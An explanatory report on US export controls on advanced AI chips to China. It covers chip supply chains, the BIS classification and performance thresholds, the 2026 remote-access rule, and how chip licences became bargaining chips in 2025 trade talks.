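# US-China export controls on AI technology and international security cooperation

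## Why computer chips became the centre of US-China rivalry

Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to get a government licence before sending advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, or the most advanced machines for making them, to China. China has responded with its own licence requirements, chiefly on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. The American measures rest on two features of the industry. Developers of large AI models need enormous numbers of chips, and a small number of companies in the United States and friendly countries control most stages of chip production.

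### What an AI chip does

A chip is a set of electronic circuits on a piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. The main processor in a laptop handles varied instructions largely one after another, while an AI chip performs many identical, independent calculations at once. AI chips also work with less precise numbers, so each calculation needs fewer transistors, according to *AI Chips*, a 2020 primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

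This design suits AI because a language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers. To train one, developers feed text through the model, measure how badly it predicted the next word, adjust the numbers slightly and repeat. Running the finished model, called inference, takes another round of multiplication for each piece of an answer. A single chip would take more than 800 years to do what 10,000 chips do in a month, so developers link thousands of them in data centres. The resulting processing capacity is usually called "compute".

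The number of chips involved has grown quickly. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* gives an estimated 10,000 Nvidia chips for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, a reported 25,000 newer ones for GPT-4 in 2023, and 400,000 still newer ones for a planned OpenAI data centre. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts OpenAI's total capacity at about 1.7 million "H100-equivalents" in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026). Its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines this unit by comparing a chip's peak speed with that of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022. The total covers research and customer service as well as training, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier figures.

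The age of a country's chips matters as well as their number. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), computation per dollar has doubled roughly every two and a half years, and developers typically stop using a leading chip for the largest new models about four years after its release. Countries that cannot buy new chips therefore fall behind those that can, even if they keep all the chips they own.

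### Who controls each stage of production

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia design a chip by using specialised software to turn a description of the circuit's logic into a physical layout, which takes a year or longer. Most designers then send the layout to a fabrication plant, or "fab", where machines coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask that works like a stencil, and etch away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. They repeat this, with variations, over hundreds of steps. Printing the pattern with light is called lithography, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

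The last step is packaging. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, places the processor beside stacks of fast "high-bandwidth" memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found that by late 2025 memory made up about two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs.

Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* maps the lesser-known suppliers. The shares for software and tools below come from it and use industry data from around 2021.

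| Stage or input | Main suppliers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon (US); Huawei (China) | Nvidia: over 66% of AI computing capacity in use |
| Design software | US companies | 96% US |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | Sole supplier |
| Older "immersion" lithography machines | ASML; Nikon (Japan) | 91% and 9% |
| Tools that apply light-sensitive coatings | Screen, Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 96% Japan |
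| Advanced masks | Japan, US, Taiwan | 53%, 40% and 7% |
| Plasma deposition tools, which add thin films | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US) | 91% US |
| Fabrication of AI chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | Nearly all |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | Most of world supply |

TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML first, with $27.5 billion of a $136.2 billion market, and places three American companies and one Japanese company in the next four places. Japanese companies also supply many of the essential materials for chipmaking, according to CEIC's *Semiconductor investment spreads upstream to chipmaking equipment*.

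A high market share does not always give much control. American companies sell almost all the design software, yet China, South Korea and several European countries design their own chips, and Lin points out that software is easier to transfer than a machine. Japan makes 88% of the tools that move wafers around a fab, but these are fairly simple and five other countries also produce them. EUV machines give far more control because they have only one supplier. It is less clear how much control the machines just below EUV give. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC is widely reported to have used older lithography machines to make fairly advanced chips for Huawei's phones. Huawei also designs AI chips, which it produces through a supply chain separate from Nvidia's, and Epoch AI estimates that they made up about 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025.

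### Export controls, sanctions and tariffs

An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. It can depend on the item, its intended use or the buyer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the chip rules. Its November 2026 rule is an example of a control based on use. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Officials may grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions.

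A sanction is a penalty or prohibition aimed at a named country, company or person. Sanctions and export controls overlap in the Entity List, on which BIS names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled US items without a licence. The list is legally an export control, though its effect on a listed company may be much like that of a sanction.

An export control stops goods from leaving a country, whereas a tariff taxes goods coming in and lets anyone willing to pay it keep trading. The exporter at home is usually the first to lose money from an export control.

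Export controls mostly concern "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. AI chips are a difficult case because the same chip can serve both uses. A data centre that trains a chatbot can also train software to pick out targets in satellite images, and regulators cannot tell from the chip how it will be used.

### Weaponized interdependence

In *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman developed the best-known theory of how concentration in an industry gives a state power. They begin with the shape of economic networks. Newcomers to a network tend to connect to the members that already have the most connections, because a widely used service is worth more to each user and large suppliers learn faster. Companies looking for efficiency thus create hubs that no government planned. An established hub is hard to replace because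 a challenger has to persuade many users to move at the same time.

A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Besides having the hub on its territory, the government needs laws and agencies that can compel the hub's owners. In one of their two main cases, the United States and its European allies, acting together, could both obtain data from SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments, and exclude banks from it. In the other, the internet, American agencies could collect vast amounts of traffic but had no legal means of making companies shut other states out. A market with many suppliers, such as oil, has no single point of control to exploit.

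Fishman, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, sets the bar for a usable chokepoint at a near monopoly. He counts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market, at more than 85%, as meeting it, along with China's refining of roughly 90% of the world's rare earths. (Epoch AI's lower figure for Nvidia measures computing capacity in use, including the chips that Google designs for its own data centres.)

American companies dominate chip design and several kinds of chipmaking tool, but the most critical machine is Dutch and the most important fabs are in Taiwan. Farrell and Newman expect states that share control of a supply chain in this way to have to coordinate with one another, which implies that Washington needs other governments' help. The United States has coordinated with them, and it has also used its foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to goods made abroad with American technology.

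The same theory explains why denying access to a technology encourages the targets to develop alternatives. A Chinese company that can buy the best chips freely has little reason to pay for a worse domestic one. If Washington blocks the sale, or the company expects it to, the domestic chip becomes worth buying, and the sales give its maker revenue and experience. Farrell and Newman argue that states remain in a network only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Before the First World War, when Britain dominated undersea telegraph cables, Germany turned to wireless. The US decision in 2018 to cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from American suppliers appears to have led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman thought the greater danger to American power came from allies, who control hubs themselves or could build new ones.

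Farrell and Newman's argument fits chips imperfectly. They tested it on finance and the internet, and mentioned supply chains only as a place where similar patterns seemed to hold. A new payments network is useless until many banks join it, but a Chinese lithography machine would be useful to China even if nobody else bought one. The obstacle is engineering, and the theory is little help in estimating how long that takes. It did better at predicting that others would learn the technique. In 2025, their Foreign Affairs article *The Weaponized World Economy* described the United States as discovering what it is like to have the technique used against it.

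### Washington's reasons

American officials have justified the controls largely by pointing to military-civil fusion, a Chinese national strategy that President Xi Jinping has promoted since the mid-2010s. Its purpose is to move technology, people and money between the armed forces and civilian companies and universities. If the strategy works, selling chips to a civilian buyer in China gives little assurance that they will be used for civilian purposes. Screening out military customers one at a time would then fail, and a rule covering the whole country would be easier to defend.

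Procurement records are better evidence than written policy that chips reach the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, draws on a CSET study of thousands of the PLA's public purchasing documents. The PLA asked for AI to guide drones, combine sensor data and support commanders' decisions, and often for American-designed chips to run it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that trains its models on American hardware, appears repeatedly in the documents. Bresnick, who favours stricter controls, found no sign that US companies supply the PLA directly and suspects that third-party distributors do. He also concedes that some military uses, particularly image recognition, do not need advanced chips. The documents are strong evidence of what the PLA wants, but weaker evidence of what it has received or how much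 difference the chips make.

The second American reason is broader and concerns the size of the US lead in technology. On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first major chip rules, President Joe Biden's national security adviser set out a new aim for export controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced processors and memory. It had previously used a "sliding scale", under which it tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead. A sliding scale lets China buy better chips as American chips improve, whereas the new aim gives no reason to raise the limit on what China may buy.

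Sullivan later wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that American policy had long treated China as an imitator a few steps behind, dependent on Western technology. In the 2022 speech, he also went beyond the aim of keeping chips out of weapons, describing computing as a source of economic growth as well as military strength. He cited that year's restrictions on Russia as proof that export controls could harm an adversary. But he also promised measures "tailored to our national security concerns". These two positions are hard to reconcile when the technology is used throughout the economy, and much of the later debate about the controls is over which one the United States is really pursuing.

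Some in Washington also argue for selling China more chips. They say China will stay dependent on American chips if it can buy them, while a ban speeds up its search for substitutes. Bresnick disagrees, arguing that Beijing will seek substitutes whatever Washington does.

### Beijing's reasons

China's effort to make its own chips predates the 2022 controls. Bresnick dates it to more than a decade ago, when the leadership identified advanced semiconductors as a strategic weakness, and puts continuing state investment in the tens of billions of dollars. The controls therefore cannot have caused the effort, but they may have sped it up. Ma (2026), in *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency*, a report in the state-owned *China Daily*, reports that they did and cites progress in light-sensitive coatings. A state newspaper has an interest in showing that American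 pressure has backfired, but the claim fits what Farrell and Newman would predict. Bresnick thinks stricter controls would now add little, because Beijing already assumes that Washington could cut it off at any time. China has told data centre operators to buy more than half their chips from domestic producers, while its leading companies continue to use American chips in third countries.

Beijing also objects that the controls are meant to hold China back. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of containing, encircling and suppressing China. State media commentators had already made the charge. In an opinion piece for the state broadcaster CGTN, Lamb (2022) responded to Sullivan's remarks on technological leadership by attributing a "Cold War mentality" to the US national security strategy. American officials reply that their concern is security. Sullivan's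 call for "as large of a lead as possible" makes that reply harder for Beijing to accept, because a policy of maximising the US lead would restrict many of the same goods as a policy of containment.

### Main measures, October 2022 to November 2026

Most of the American entries follow the accounts of Epoch AI and Morrison Foerster.

- **October 2022:** The United States requires licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment going to China.
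- **July 2023:** Japan begins to control more chipmaking equipment; the Netherlands follows in September.
- **August 2023:** China begins to require licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics.
- **October 2023:** The United States tightens its chip rules.
- **December 2024:** The United States restricts high-bandwidth memory; China bans gallium and germanium exports to the United States.
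- **January 2025:** The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips.
- **April 2025:** The Trump administration restricts the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market; China requires licences for seven rare earths.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **June 2025:** Washington announces a "framework deal" with China.
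- **October 2025:** China announces much wider rare-earth controls, then suspends them in November.
- **December 2025:** President Donald Trump says Nvidia may sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.
- **November 2026:** The United States requires licences for chips in data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies.

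## How the US chip rules work

The chip controls are part of the Export Administration Regulations, the general American rules for dual-use goods. An exporter classifies its product, checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use, and applies for a licence if any of these requires one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and other departments then review the application under BIS's published policy for that type of case. For example, a distributor that wants to send 1,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips to a data centre in Shanghai would follow this process.

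### From classification to licence

A distributor first needs a product's classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them fall under 4A090. The 2022 rule covered other equipment containing such chips with a general phrase about any item that met the same performance limits. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security's October chip rule, replaced that phrase with a ".z" label in nine existing categories. Exporters must put the labels on export filings and invoices, partly because foreign companies had asked for a way to know when they held a controlled item. Companies normally classify their own goods, so the label is reliable only if the seller is honest.

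Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on its destination. China, including Hong Kong, belongs to Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. BIS at first required chip licences only for China and Macau. In October 2023 it added most countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China. A seller also needs a licence to supply a company anywhere in the world if that company, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. Shipping records show where a chip was delivered, but not where it goes afterwards. Ownership is harder to establish than the place of delivery, because a parent can own a company through several layers of subsidiaries.

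The distributor must also check every party to the sale against the Entity List. If a listed organisation is the purchaser, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user, the sale needs a licence, often even for goods that other Chinese buyers can get without one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 140 organisations in December 2024 (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). A listed company can get around a name check by setting up a firm under a new name. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to affiliates of listed organisations, then suspended the change that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, an unlisted subsidiary can generally buy what its listed parent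 cannot, as long as it is not buying for the parent.

An export may need a licence because of its intended use, even if neither the product nor the buyer would otherwise require one. The most relevant uses are building or running a supercomputer, making advanced chips, and making chipmaking equipment. The exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" of such a use, which under the regulations includes awareness that the use is highly probable. BIS expects exporters to weigh what they learn in the normal course of business and to follow up on warning signs, such as a chipmaker's plans for more advanced production. It does not expect a signed statement from every computer user in China. One commenter pointed out that a Chinese computer centre could be below the supercomputer threshold when it buys and quietly exceed it later with parts from elsewhere. BIS replied that it would keep adding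 supercomputer operators to the Entity List, but it can list only the operators it has identified.

The Shanghai shipment needs a licence because of both the product and the destination. Under the October 2023 rule, BIS reviewed such applications with a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse them without an exceptional reason to approve. Applications to export to a locally owned buyer in a D:1 or D:4 country outside D:5 had a presumption of approval. Since January 2026, BIS has been willing to review some applications for exports to China case by case, with neither presumption. Whether an application qualifies depends first on how fast the chip is.

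### Measuring a chip

BIS measures speed as total processing performance (TPP). It multiplies the operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the bit length of the operation, which is the number of binary digits in the values the chip handles:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Nvidia lists the H200 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The chip does about twice as many operations with 8-bit numbers, so the result hardly changes. If the results differ between bit lengths, the rules use the highest. Chipmakers often advertise twice the speed by assuming that the chip can skip zeros in the data, but TPP excludes that gain.

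In October 2022 BIS controlled a chip only if it reached 4,800 on this scale and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes (GB) of data a second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB a second. The links mattered because chips that train a model together constantly pass results to one another. About a month later Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 GB a second. It later did the same to the H100 to make the H800. Both chips calculated as fast as the originals, and neither needed a licence. The slower links made training somewhat less efficient, but engineers could recover part of the loss by having the chips calculate while data moved between them.

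BIS dropped the link-speed condition in October 2023, so a TPP of 4,800 became enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls. It also added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon with modern, three-dimensional transistors. Without the density measure, a company could replace one fast chip with several small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, and join them in a server. Small, efficient chips of that kind exceed the density limit because they do a lot of work per square millimetre.

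| Classification | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

BIS created an exception that lets sellers of chips in the 3A090.b band notify it of a planned shipment instead of applying for a licence. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt from 3A090 if their maker neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. This exemption protects sales of gaming hardware, but it also makes part of the classification depend on how a company describes its own product.

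Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, came in just under the new limits. At a reported 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, it has a TPP of 2,368, against a threshold of 2,400. Dividing that by the chip's area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9, against a threshold of 3.2. The H20 needed no licence until April 2025, when the government imposed a separate requirement on it. TPP does not account for memory speed, and the H20 reads its memory faster than the much more powerful H100 does. A language model answering a user spends much of its time fetching its parameters from memory, so the H20 is better at inference than its TPP would indicate.

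The table applies the formula to six chips, using the makers' specifications except for the H20, whose figures come from press reports. The last column shows whether each chip falls below the two limits that BIS set in January 2026, a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB a second.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Below both 2026 limits? |
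|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,039 | Yes |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | about 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |

The performance tests depend less on anyone's honesty than the other checks do. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed and memory bandwidth, and an engineer who opens the package can measure the silicon. But publishing a limit lets designers build chips to fit within it, as they did with the A800 and the H20.

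### Chips made outside the United States

Most AI chips come from Taiwan, so a rule limited to goods leaving the United States would miss them. American law also covers foreign-made goods if controlled American parts make up more than a permitted share of their value. The foreign direct product rule adds goods made directly from certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment came from such technology. Practically every advanced chip factory in the world fits that description because so much design software and chipmaking equipment is American.

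BIS has written several versions of this rule. One covers chips that meet the 3A090 limits, another covers goods for supercomputers, and another depends on the buyer, applying to organisations with a "footnote 4" beside their names on the Entity List. In October 2023 BIS gave that footnote to two Chinese chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that a foundry now needs a licence before it can deliver chips it makes for them. TSMC, for example, would need US permission to send Biren chips made from Biren's design, even though no American company took part in the order.

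BIS reads the footnote broadly. One company asked about a manufacturer that buys components from a listed firm and adds a foreign-made part to them. The listed firm neither receives the result nor earns anything from the work. BIS answered that the foreign-made part still needs a licence.

A manufacturer several steps down a supply chain often cannot tell which tools made a component. BIS has published a model certificate that suppliers can sign for their customers, so in practice much of the rule's reach depends on a series of written assurances. Commenters warned that the rule would push foreign companies to remove American technology from their products, which is what Farrell and Newman's theory predicts. BIS refused to narrow the rule but said it was watching for signs of this.

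A foundry sees a chip's layout but may not know what the chip is for or who will end up with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a data-centre chip under 3A090.a, unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer. They can overcome the presumption with evidence, such as a trusted packager's statement that the chip has too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule leaves them fewer ways to do so, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

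### Memory and chipmaking machines

China could also make its own AI chips, which takes high-bandwidth memory and advanced factories. BIS began controlling the memory in December 2024 under a new category, 3A090.c. The test again uses a density, in this case the memory's bandwidth divided by the area of its package, and the limit is 2 GB a second per square millimetre. The control applies to memory sold separately. Once a manufacturer has packaged the memory with a processor, BIS assesses the processor instead. Chinese designers such as Huawei therefore lost legal access to the memory for their own AI chips, while Nvidia could keep selling the H20, which contains the same kind of memory.

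The controls on chipmaking machines depend partly on a machine's specifications and partly on its use. Since October 2022 exporters have needed licences for certain listed machines, whatever their purpose. They have also needed licences for almost any American item that they know will help a Chinese fab make "advanced-node" chips. The term covers processors at what the industry calls the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or finer, and the more advanced kinds of memory. American citizens and companies need a licence to support such production even if they supply no American goods.

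Spare parts matter a great deal because a fab's machines need constant upkeep. A commenter asked BIS to let exporters use the ordinary exceptions for replacement parts when a Chinese customer had lawfully bought the machine before the 2022 rule. BIS refused because the parts would keep existing machines running, and it no longer wanted to support those machines. It gave a similar reason for starting the 2022 controls suddenly, saying that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up on important tools and components.

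The use test depends on knowing what a factory makes, but some machines can produce both older and advanced chips. A seller learns about the production line from the customer's statements, trade data and the engineers who service the equipment, and the customer has reason to say little. Naming factories on the Entity List removes much of this uncertainty, because the seller then only has to recognise the name. BIS named more factories in December 2024. Many of its new listings concerned advanced chip production, and some carried a new "footnote 5", which extends American licensing to foreign-made equipment going to those organisations.

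The December 2024 rules also widened the technical lists. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS added eight classifications and revised eight more, covering memory, chipmaking equipment and related software and technology. It also wrote two new foreign direct product rules, one for footnote 5 and one for equipment generally. Both exempt exports from countries such as Japan and the Netherlands. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aim as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its development of a domestic chip industry. The second aim goes well beyond keeping particular chips from the PLA and is closer to Sullivan's call for the largest possible lead.

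### Case-by-case review since January 2026

Thirteen months later BIS loosened the controls on chips, for reasons related to trade bargaining. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below the two limits in the table above. BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X's TPP is less than half a percent below the limit, so officials probably set the limit to include it. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which makes it harder for a company to design a new product up to the limit, as Nvidia did with the H20.

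The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. If the distributor ships its 1,000 H200s to Shanghai directly from a factory in Taiwan, BIS still presumes denial. It does the same if a Chinese company wants the chips for a data centre it owns in Malaysia, so a Chinese buyer can have a better chance of getting an H200 in China than abroad.

The exporter has to certify several facts to qualify for review. BIS has promised to check the certifications routinely, using whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but some are much easier to check than others.

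| Condition | Evidence the exporter provides | How far BIS can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is below both limits | Results from an independent US laboratory | Directly, by measurement |
| Sales to China stay within 50% of US sales | Sales figures | Against invoices and export filings |
| US customers face no delay, and US orders lose no foundry capacity | A certification with supporting data | Order books show delays; what a foundry would otherwise have made is partly guesswork |
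| The chips have no military or weapons use or user | A confirmation | Against lists of names, but hardly at all once the chips are in use |
| Prohibited users get no remote access | The buyer's screening procedures and a list of intended remote users | Against the names on the list, but not users hiding behind them |
| Cloud customers do not pass trained models to undisclosed users | Assurances that the exporter gets from the buyer | Barely, because a model is a file that anyone can copy |
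| The site is secure | A description | By a visit, if China allows one |

The laboratory that tests the chips must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the sale. It chooses a sample from each shipment and checks the chips' speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed. These tests are good evidence of what leaves the country, but they do not show what happens to the chips in China. For that, BIS relies on the exporter, who relies largely on the buyer. The list of remote users must include those in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and four other places, as well as companies based there. A military laboratory that rented the chips through an unlisted intermediary would not appear on the list.

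BIS measures the 50% cap by the amount of product shipped in its introduction to the rule, but by total TPP in the legal text. For a single model the two measures are equivalent, because every H200 has the same TPP. The cap grows over time because it is based on all US sales from the product's launch to the date of the application. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to users in the United States, it could ask to send up to 500,000 to China. The cap keeps China's supply of any one model below America's, but China could still receive a large number of chips if the model sold well in the United States.

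### Renting chips in other countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid the chip export rules by renting computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert by the law firm Wiley, reports that BIS concluded in 2009 that selling computing time over a network is not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The customer receives results, and the hardware stays where it is. A commenter raised the gap after the 2022 rule, and in October 2023 BIS said it shared the concern and was still considering what to do. As late as June 2026, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* described guidance that Chinese-owned companies abroad still needed licensed chips, but that genuine data centre operators could keep using the chips they had.

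The new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), makes the unusual statement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The rule regulates the chips and not the rental itself, so it leaves the old opinion partly in place. The licence requirement in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers data centres that serve companies from Macau or any D:5 country, not only China, if those companies get a "significant volume" of computing power. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

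"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, which is about 758 H200s at 15,824 TPP each, or 333 B200s. The distributor's 1,000 H200s total 15.8 million TPP, so the distributor would need a licence to send them to a data centre in Malaysia that planned to rent them all to a Chinese company.

The threshold is low compared with the largest AI projects. The 25,000 A100s that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4 add up to about 125 million TPP, ten times as much. But TPP measures only a computer's size, not how long it is used. DeepSeek reported training its 2024 V3 model with about 2.8 million hours of H800 time. That would take roughly five months on 758 H200s, which have the same peak speed as H800s. A company willing to wait could therefore train a substantial model without exceeding the threshold, though it would struggle to keep up with competitors who have far more chips.

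An operator cannot avoid the threshold just by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning networked sites that share resources, balance work among themselves and copy data as one system. Officials can look for cables and shared software. Many ordinary cloud companies also connect their sites this way, however, so BIS may count those sites together. A Chinese company that rented 700 H200s from each of several unconnected operators would seem to stay under the limit at every one. It would have trouble training a single model across them, but it could easily use them to answer customers' questions, because that work divides into small, separate tasks.

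The rule also covers changes of use. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents more than the threshold to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point, even if they had no part in the original export. Data centres that already served Chinese companies at that scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat is more serious for a business that has to keep buying new chips than for one that plans to run its present chips until they wear out. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

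Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt. The exemption is subject to monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or tighten their access to chips. The same rule formally abolished the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule.

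A data centre operator knows more about chip use than a chip exporter does, including how many chips each customer uses, for how long and who pays. BIS requires operators to investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership, but a Chinese company that rents through a foreign reseller can be difficult to recognise. Operators may also have to find out what customers are doing with the chips, because BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for social media users. The same chips can run a recommender or train a language model, so the operator has to rely on what its customers tell it unless it inspects their work, which many of them would refuse to allow.

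## Chip licences in US-China trade bargaining

The looser licensing policy of January 2026 followed a year of trade talks in which Washington restricted chips, released them again and twice asked for a share of the proceeds. American export law gives little room for this. According to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, a study by the think tank CSIS, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 limits controls to genuine national security concerns and specific foreign policy aims, such as protecting human rights. In 2018 President Trump lifted the ban on ZTE during trade talks, after Xi had asked for help, and ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty. CSIS's claim that governments never used export controls as bargaining chips in the past is therefore slightly too strong. But the ZTE ban punished one company for breaking US sanctions, while the bargaining of 2025 concerned whole classes of chips that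 officials had described as a danger to national security.

### The H20 and the 15% payment

In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. That month Trump also raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and China began to require licences to export seven rare earths. US officials had discussed restricting the H20 since at least January, when DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones, so the timing does not prove that Washington stopped the chip to have something to trade.

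The next restriction looks much more like a bargaining tool. In late May, while American officials were complaining that China was slow to release rare earths, BIS told the main American suppliers of chip design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July, after the two governments had agreed their "framework deal". A six-week interruption could affect a negotiation considerably but do little to China's chip industry, because designing a chip takes a year or longer.

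In mid-July Nvidia announced that the US government had promised it licences for the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision to the agreement on rare-earth magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 controls a negotiating chip that Washington had used in the talks. In August Trump said Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China, and that he had first asked for 20%. AMD accepted the same terms for its own China chip.

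The payment was legally awkward because the 2018 act bars the government from charging a fee for considering a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Later that month, Nvidia said the government had not published a regulation to implement the arrangement.

The deal was also hard to reconcile with the reason for the control. A 15% payment does not make the H20 any less useful to the PLA, and if the chip would not have helped the PLA anyway, officials had no security reason to stop the sale. A defender of the deal could say that the risk was small and that rare earths were worth it. That is a reasonable judgement for a government to make, but it makes the control negotiable, and China can then expect to bargain over the next one.

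On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, citing calls in the US Congress for exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from ordering it. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter in which the restriction began to about $50 million in the quarter to late October 2025. The US government's 15 per cent share of the latter would be about $7.5 million.

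### Subsidiaries for rare earths

On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the affiliates rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones and closed an easy way around the list. Ten days later China announced rare-earth controls much broader than its April controls, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October. In November Washington suspended the affiliates rule for a year, and Beijing suspended its October controls.

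This deal was the clearest exchange in the sequence, since each government gave up a specific measure at about the same time. It is less certain that the affiliates rule caused the Chinese controls. Beijing named the rule among its grievances, but controls that broad probably took longer to draft than the ten days between the two measures. The rule may have affected the timing of China's controls more than their content.

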